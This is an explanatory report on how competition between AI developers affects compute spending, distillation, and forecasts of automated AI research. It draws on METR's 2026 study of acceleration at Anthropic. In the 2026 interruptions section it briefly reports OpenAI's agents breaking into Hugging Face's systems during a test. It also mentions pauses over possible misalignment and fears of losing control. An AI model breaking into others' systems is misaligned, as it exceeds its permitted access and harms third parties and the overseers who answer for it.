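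Executives have good reason to talk to shareholders about customers rather than fears, so their companies' actions may be more informative than their statements. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) notes that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have both said they are comfortable letting others lead at the frontier. Both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. A company that cared above all about building AGI first would probably keep that capacity for itself.

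Growth in cloud revenue explains much of the spending. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48 percent. But some of these companies' biggest cloud customers are AI developers, which need chips for research as well as for serving their own customers. If OpenAI orders more chips because it fears competition from Anthropic, the cloud company's accounts show the order as ordinary demand.

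Developers also have to expect enough revenue to pay for the compute they order. Amodei said in February 2026 that if Anthropic bought compute expecting revenue to grow tenfold a year and it grew only fivefold, or if the growth came a year late, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). This caution has limited Anthropic's compute spending, but the spending has still grown about fourfold a year.

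Cheaper chips help explain the growth in compute, but little of the recent growth in spending. Falling prices can raise total spending if they make many new uses worthwhile, but some hardware became more expensive in 2026. Amazon raised its planned investment for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion, citing memory prices, according to The Signal, a newsletter. That extra $20 billion is between a fifth and a quarter of the increase in the four companies' plans since January, and it may not add any compute.

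Easy finance has mattered more. Epoch AI cites an optimistic projection, reported by The Information, that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation in 2025, on revenue of $4.5 billion. On that projection, its costs would be more than twice its revenue, with investors covering the difference. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. Larger companies use outside money too. Meta is putting up only 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will then lease.

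Investors became less patient in the autumn. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was $62 billion over the latest 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Alphabet's shares dropped almost 13 percent in a day even though its cloud business grew. Alphabet and Amazon still plan to invest more in 2027. Subhani (2026), in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, expects demand to keep the boom going.

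Competition probably increases spending most on the chips that AI developers order for research, since a monopolist could run the same experiments more slowly. But the published accounts do not separate those orders from the rest, and competition does not explain the whole $730 billion.

### What developers use their chips for

Epoch AI's finding that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs in 2024 rests on financial documents that OpenAI showed to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which raised the research figure for 2024 to $2 billion. On that assumption, research and development accounted for $5 billion of the $6.8 billion total, or 74 percent. That is well above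 the 50 percent research share in Gan's model, but it excludes Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

The estimate for final runs is rougher. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive model released in the period, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The resulting cost ranges from about $130 million, using all the low figures, to $1.2 billion, using all the high ones. Even at the high end, most of the $5 billion went to something other than the final runs.

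Final training runs also account for a minority of research compute spending at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Both had to disclose their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 22.6 percent of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year and Z.ai $216 million.

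If followers could copy what works, they would need few experiments and could put most of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax's higher share for final runs supports this slightly, but about 40 percent of its spending on those runs went to a single video model. Without its video models, the share falls to around 12 percent. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to draw a firm conclusion, though both followers clearly still had to do a lot of their own exploration.

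Anthropic published its own figures for one week in July in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Safety's share was 6 percent of all research compute and about 12 percent for research that AI itself carried out. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic considers these figures conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability, and the compute that runs its safety filters. Safety research also tends to need less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many people work on it.

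The disclosure helps estimate how much a developer could gain by reallocating its chips. If the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, as Gan assumes, then moving all of Anthropic's safety compute to capability research would speed up progress by only about 3 percent. Serving customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026. If all other compute already went to research, moving this share there too would raise the pace by 17 to 27 percent, but the company would lose nearly all its revenue. A fourfold increase in total compute, which Anthropic has been getting about once a year, would double the pace. At least at Anthropic, competition can therefore affect progress far more by changing the total compute budget than by changing how it is divided.

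Anthropic expects its compute allocation to change if developers agree to slow down. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company chose to track compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs. Nobody has verified these figures yet, and other developers might distinguish safety from capability differently.

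### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies that spend so much less can compete at the frontier by using their chips more efficiently. They could invent better methods than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models.

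None of these narrows the gap unless it helps the follower more than the leader. Suppose the leader has 100 units of effective compute and the follower has 10. If both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, they have 200 and 20, still a tenfold difference. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, as in the earlier worked example, the follower stays 11 months behind. Both companies reach any given capability level about three months sooner, so a shared discovery can bring AGI nearer without changing who gets there first. If a method quadrupled the follower's efficiency and did nothing for the leader, the follower's lag would fall from 11 months to a little over four.

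Developers behind the leaders also invent new methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, designed a model that needs less memory while it writes, and developed a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. A company short of chips also has more reason to try an unproven method that could save a lot of compute, since a failure wastes less in a small training run than in a large one. But testing ideas takes compute, and some methods work best at a scale that only the leaders can afford. The leaders also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks the leaders are more likely to make the important discoveries, and notes that Google and OpenAI produced the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

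Advances in AI can be copied quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several rivals produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its reasoning model, R1. Its estimate for o1, which is speculative, is 4 × 10^25. Knowing that something is possible helps a lot, because a company can then put all its effort into one approach.

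Leaders also learn from followers, especially when followers publish their models and methods, and researchers move in both directions. A company that learned every secret of a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving its models. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

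### Distillation and the argument over it

Training on a stronger model's output (distillation) is more promising for followers because the leader gains little from it. DeepSeek used R1's output to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and on hard science questions they matched models with several times as much pretraining compute. In some comparisons on competition mathematics, they matched models with more than a hundred times as much, which suggests that distillation works best for narrow skills. Across broader sets of tests, Epoch AI estimates a gain of perhaps several-fold but calls the evidence patchy.

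The technique has limits. The smallest of those Qwen models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84 percent in mathematics, compared with R1's 97, but only 34 percent on the science questions, compared with R1's 72. Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, which a follower would have to fund itself. A leader can stop selling access to its best model.

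Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It counted more than 13 million exchanges with MiniMax alone, which may have yielded 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of training data. Around 4 billion are enough to distil R1. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models.

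*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports disagreement about how much distillation matters. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique.

By a rough calculation, if distillation makes a follower four times as efficient, it is worth almost seven months of progress at 12-fold annual growth. That could well be the largest single help a Chinese developer gets, but a company with a tenth of the compute would still be more than four months behind. The observed lag is roughly that size. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, from Z.ai, matched the cybersecurity test scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.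 But cybersecurity is only one capability, and copied methods or good research at Z.ai could also produce a similar lag. Nobody outside these companies can say how the models would have turned out without the distilled data.

### Copying and the incentive to invest

How copying affects the date of AGI depends largely on how it changes investment by the leading companies. They may invest less because rivals will soon copy their discoveries, or more because they will soon lose their lead if they stop improving.

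An example with invented numbers shows how both effects can operate at once. Suppose a discovery costs $1 billion and earns the company that makes it an extra $200 million a month until rivals copy it. The investment pays only if copying takes more than five months. Now suppose that if the company doesn't invest, a rival will make the discovery and take $100 million a month of the company's existing profits until the company catches up. Making the discovery is then worth $300 million a month, and the investment pays if copying takes more than about three months and ten days. Faster copying still discourages research, but companies that fear falling behind will invest even if they expect to be copied somewhat sooner.

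Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. It concluded that a company would find it hard to keep an advantage with a fixed level of capability and would have to keep improving its models or offer better services around them. Zuckerberg similarly says that rivals absorb breakthroughs within months, which he thinks makes even a small lead valuable.

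Leaders have kept increasing their spending through several years of fast copying, so copying has clearly not destroyed the incentive to invest, though it may have reduced it. Leaders might have spent even more if they had expected to keep their discoveries to themselves for two years, but there has been no period of slow copying to compare. Epoch AI also considers research the main reason AI companies lose money, which makes copying attractive and going first a heavy financial burden. The reaction to watch for is a leader keeping its best models for internal use, which would slow distillation but also make it harder for outsiders to tell how far AI had advanced.

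### ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1

Sudden events can serve as natural experiments if they change the pressure of competition and little else. Few of them do.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and an investment boom followed. Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue roughly tripled, to $47.5 billion, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024. Google had developed much of the underlying technology, but Siegler describes the company as caught unprepared. In April 2023 it merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google already had the researchers, chips and money, so its sudden change of course is among the best evidence that a rival's success can make a company move faster.

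ChatGPT also showed that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use a chatbot. A monopolist that discovered such demand would have invested heavily too. ChatGPT's release did not immediately lead to more capable models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but according to its system card, OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

The boom very probably sped up progress in later years, since developers used the new chips to train models and run experiments. But growth in the compute used for training runs shows no obvious jump. It was about 4.1-fold a year up to 2023 and about 4.5-fold a year in the 2025 trend, though the two figures cover different sets of models. One plausible reading is that ChatGPT mainly sustained an expensive trend that would otherwise have ended for lack of money.

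DeepSeek released R1 with open weights in January 2025, and the model came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests. Investors briefly concluded that AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the new competitor and said the company would "pull up some releases". Several Chinese developers, including Baidu, began to publish their models' weights, and Baidu cited DeepSeek as a reason.

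Spending rose after DeepSeek released R1. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested about $250 billion in 2024 and $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone, judging from Fitzgerald's growth figures. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But R1 may not explain the increase. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres, the day after R1's release, so they must have prepared it long before. Reasoning models gave developers another reason to buy chips, regardless of who built them.

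The episode is therefore good evidence about release dates but not about the pace of progress. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, suggests that faster releases can even conflict with faster progress. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because a larger training run would have taken longer and strong market pressure made OpenAI unwilling to wait. If so, competition gave customers a model sooner, but a less capable one than they would have had later.

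### Two interruptions in 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the export-control order and its background, including the June executive order on testing new models. The withdrawal is useful as an experiment because the government chose the timing, which therefore did not depend on whether Anthropic's research was going well.

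But the interruption lasted only 19 days, and Anthropic was not the only company affected. OpenAI, its main rival, limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so it could not take full advantage. Customers lost access to Anthropic's models, but there is no sign that development stopped. Anthropic launched another model, Claude Opus 5, on July 24. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company's compute spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter.

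The withdrawal could have helped Anthropic's research slightly by freeing chips that had been serving customers. If all those chips had gone to research for 19 days, the extra progress under the square-root rule would have been at most about five days' worth. The order could also have slowed research if it kept Anthropic's own staff from using the models. Either effect is too small to detect in any measure of AI progress, and a short interruption is a poor guide to how a year-long ban would affect revenue and investment.

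In August 2026 the leading AI developers seemed to slow down. Siegler compares this to the caution flag in a motor race, which requires drivers to slow down and forbids overtaking. Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back, and OpenAI said it was pausing development of its most capable ones while it worked on possible misalignment. Siegler suggests that the companies may have been afraid of losing control of their models, short of compute, eager to reduce their losses before selling shares to the public, or trying to keep out newcomers. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, leans towards the commercial explanation, arguing that a costly race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch.

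In July, OpenAI's agents had also broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In early August, the White House completed a secret framework for testing models before release. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticises the framework for not clearly defining which models it covers. Companies unsure of the rules would have had reason to wait.

During the lull, more than one leading developer slowed down at once without a formal agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts this when firms think the danger is high enough and can see each other hold back. A simpler explanation is that the same accident and the same government framework affected all of them, and this fits the timing at least as well.

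OpenAI's pause went beyond a delayed release, so it may have slowed the company's work on those models. But the companies kept buying chips. The four large investors spent 22 percent more in the third quarter than in the second, and a developer that pauses one model can use its chips for other research. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it had delayed for safety testing. Public indices such as the ECI can include a model only after outsiders have tested it, so a gap between releases looks the same as a gap in progress. Distinguishing the two would require dated scores for the models that OpenAI and Anthropic were using internally that summer.

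## Measurements inside the laboratories and the timeline forecasts built on them

METR obtained internal scores of this kind from Anthropic but not from OpenAI. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. Several forecasters have since moved their dates for the automation of AI research to 2027.

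### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

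The main measurement is METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate is an average over the year, so it cannot show whether work slowed during the lull in August.

Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in the rate. That reading is much harder to defend when internal models are included.

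The 95 percent interval does not include uncertainty from the analyst's choices. Under other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this lower figure may arise because the scores understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case part of the acceleration is not real, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

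METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI's own contribution explains perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a larger part when it began in late 2025. Reinforcement learning may have been one of them. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

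The public cannot check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition therefore limits what outsiders can learn about the pace of research. Even the people who saw the evidence disagreed about parts of it, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

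Anthropic gave a lower public estimate in August, when it said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document.

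The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Before its public offering, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

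### Work without clear answers

The doubling applies to well-specified tasks, where success can be checked by a computer or against an answer key. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so models probably improve fastest on them. When researchers choose a research direction, however, they may not know for months whether they chose well. AGI requires both kinds of work, and Anthropic could double its pace on well-specified tasks while making much slower progress on work like choosing research directions.

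Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, examined the second kind in METR's capability update of November 20. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

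These results are reasons to doubt that AI can run a research programme alone in late 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about 2027. The score is zero if no design is useful, however close models are to producing one, so later tests are needed to show how fast their judgment is improving.

Even on well-specified tasks, the same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fits one straight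 line to the whole record treats the two as equal gains.

### OpenAI's record of its own agents

On November 18, OpenAI published figures from its own research. It estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

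In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Fitting a simple curve to each month's two figures suggests that this length doubled every three to five months, which is close to the recent trend on METR's tests. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, in which case the agents improved faster than these figures suggest.

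However, the tasks AI can reliably complete appear much shorter in the laboratories' internal data than on METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates of the task length that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gives about 27 hours for the best models on September 1. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's internal data is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and his estimate from Google's is about nine minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

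Part of this gap comes from the 80 percent standard. The agents' success rate falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so the same OpenAI data give a horizon of a little over two hours at 50 percent success. Real research also includes tasks that nobody could complete as stated, which lower the success rate. Still, Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can delegate without supervision.

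OpenAI's researchers still use the agents heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users used as much as $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, well above a junior researcher's pay. But if 3,000 researchers each used twice the median, the total would be $3.6 billion, or about 7 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Under the rough test described earlier, AI researchers would have to take up about half of the research budget, so OpenAI's software loop would still be too weak to sustain itself.

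### From a doubled pace to a date

On November 6, the day after METR published its study, Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be to double the company's pace. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra works backwards from effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to supply all the extra growth. If algorithms previously supplied half of the growth in effective compute, doubling its growth rate requires them to improve three times as fast. If they supplied two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

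Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiments grow only at their old rate, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of researchers' output. For discovery to go two to three times as fast, their output has to rise four- to ninefold. Faster discovery also uses up ideas faster, so keeping up the pace takes more and more help from AI. Cotra's final guess is that output has to rise about tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic's staff informally report, though the calculation would give a smaller number if researchers mattered more than experiments.

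OpenAI's figures are hard to reconcile with this. If AI did 46 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, people's output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.46), or 1.85. For a tenfold gain, AI would have to do 90 percent of the work. The share of tasks that agents complete unaided understates their help, because agents that fail a task can still save a researcher time. Anthropic may also be ahead of OpenAI. But these two factors would have to explain the large gap between a 1.85-fold gain and a tenfold one.

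Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, or by about November 2027. In an illustration with invented numbers, Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress at the old rate in one year, and each further two years' worth doubles the pace. The next two years' worth then takes six months, the one after that three, and so on, so all the later steps fit within 12 months, however many there are.

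The weak point is the assumption that the pace of progress keeps doubling. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) has moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, because AI is better at it than he had realised and is improving faster, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. A doubling achieved mostly through extra labour contradicts the economists who thought that a shortage of compute would prevent any large speed-up. A compute shortage could still prevent the next doubling, although METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year.

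### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project simulates the leading company's chips, staff and algorithms over time instead of extending one trend. As effective compute grows in the model, AI takes over more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments, a skill the forecasters call research taste. Both changes speed up algorithmic progress, which raises effective compute further. In the model, AI reaches a milestone when effective compute rises to the level the forecasters think that milestone requires.

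That level is hard to set. The forecasters first relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. In August they added two other methods, one based on revenue and one based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer the uplift method.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* includes a forecast simple enough to calculate by hand. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026 and thought an Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20. He expected uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If uplift in August was only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study whose authors thought it biased downwards, the Automated Coder would arrive a year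 later, in May 2029.

On August 16, after weighing all their methods, Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland gave median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, respectively. Lifland gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after October 2070.

METR's study changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) within three months. On November 10, they all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given even the superhuman researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

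To reach the new dates, they ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those runs was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. They were right not to simply adopt the February date. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, fewer than 4 percent of runs had reached 1.7 by November. If a model made what seems to have happened so unlikely, the few runs that matched it may have done so for the wrong reasons.

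Their simpler methods mostly give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These methods extend trends in research taste, staff reports of uplift, or Anthropic's count of how many research tasks it has automated. Most of them use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data came from independent sources. An error in how Anthropic's staff judge their own productivity, or in how the company scores its models, would affect several of the methods.

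These forecasters have also changed their minds often. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Four months later he moved it to November 2027. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), another revised forecast, argued that automating all AI research before 2028 would probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough.

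### A longer wait

Thomas Kwa expected a longer wait in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In February 2026, his median date for the automation of more than 99 percent of AI research and development was 2032. He built his eight-parameter model partly because the AI Futures Project's model had 33 parameters, one of which could move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

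Two equations do the work. In the first, *S* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. As *f* rises, the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks and progress speeds up. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and compute contribute, and β determines how quickly ideas become harder to find. The second equation links automation to effective compute, *C* × *S*:

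f = 1 / (1 + (E/(C × S))^v)

*E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* determines how quickly AI takes over the rest. *f* approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. This is one of several assumptions that Kwa deliberately made cautious.

The forecast date depends heavily on the share of the work that AI can do at the start. Kwa assumed a share of 25 to 50 percent in January 2026. He also assumed that algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that rate, and with *v* in the middle of his range, AI would take about 5.3 years to go from doing 46 percent of the work to 99 percent. If OpenAI's figure of 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours held for research as a whole in October 2026, AI would reach 99 percent in early 2032.

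If Cotra is right about a tenfold gain, however, AI was already doing about 90 percent of the work at Anthropic in October. The same arithmetic gives mid-2029, or early 2028 if effective compute grows twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. This simplified calculation omits the speedup from further automation and the slower growth in staff and compute that Kwa expects after 2029. It still suggests that most of the gap between 2028 and 2032 comes from disagreement about how much AI helps today, which companies could measure.

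| Forecast | Issued | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, naive extrapolation | November 6, 2026 | Superintelligence | By about November 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 10, 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 10, 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* | August 16, 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
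| Kwa, METR | February 10, 2026 | Over 99% of AI research automated | Median of 2032 |

### Rivalry as a fixed input

None of these forecasts models how developers respond to one another. Kwa sets the number of researchers and the amount of compute in advance, so neither depends on what rivals do. Staff double every year until 2029 and then grow 10 percent a year, while compute growth slows after 2029. After 2030, his compute figures roughly follow those in the AI Futures Project's model, which simulates a single leading company. Cotra's extrapolation starts from one company's pace and leaves out the others.

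Competition still affects the forecast dates because it helped produce the measurements behind them. A forecast that extrapolates Anthropic's recent pace depends on whatever competition contributed to that pace continuing.

The AI Futures Project assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown in its November dates, as it had in its earlier ones. Its forecasters want such a slowdown and hope to prevent the timeline they forecast. Someone who expects companies to slow down deliberately has to add that delay to the dates.

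If competition eased and companies bought fewer chips, the slowdown would delay a distant milestone more than a near one. Suppose compute growth immediately fell from 2.6-fold to 1.6-fold a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale. In the version of Kwa's arithmetic that starts from 46 percent automation, the smaller training runs alone would delay the milestone by more than a year. In the faster version, which starts from 90 percent and reaches the milestone in 16 months, they would delay it by less than two months. Slower growth in experiments would add to both delays, but mostly to the longer one, because a compute shortage takes time to slow algorithmic progress. Companies have also already ordered many of the chips they will use in 2027.

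More intense competition could not bring a date in early 2028 forward by much either. If Anthropic moved every chip that serves customers to research, its pace would rise by at most 17 to 27 percent under the square-root rule, which would shorten a 16-month wait by about two to three and a half months. New data centres would mostly come too late to help, and the shorter the forecast, the less extra spending could change it. By contrast, the leading developers could delay the milestone for as long as they chose to wait.

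Delaying AGI would take restraint from more than one company. Anthropic's data support most of the forecasts that put AGI in 2027, but if Anthropic alone stopped, the date would depend on the next developer, and the best models have been only a few months apart. The time that developer needed would also depend on how much it had learned from Anthropic before the halt.

Companies can read these forecasts, and a date as close as 2027 might lead them to hurry or to seek an agreement. Either response would change the staff, compute and pace that the forecasters treated as fixed.

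## Strategic views: keep the lead, slow down together or stop

Forecasts that AI research will be automated in 2027 have made the dispute over how to respond more urgent. The Trump administration wants American companies to press ahead so that China does not win. Many employees of those companies want all developers to slow down together. MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) until somebody knows how to do it safely.

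### Keeping the lead

In the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), titled *Winning the Race*, the officials who signed the introduction named global dominance in AI as the president's goal and wrote that "The AI race is America's to win". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that in September 2026 President Trump was still promising not to "stifle" the technology.

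On the same day, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, SpaceX's AI business) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long and voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord doesn't limit speed, so a company could pass every audit and still use as many chips for research as it can buy. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

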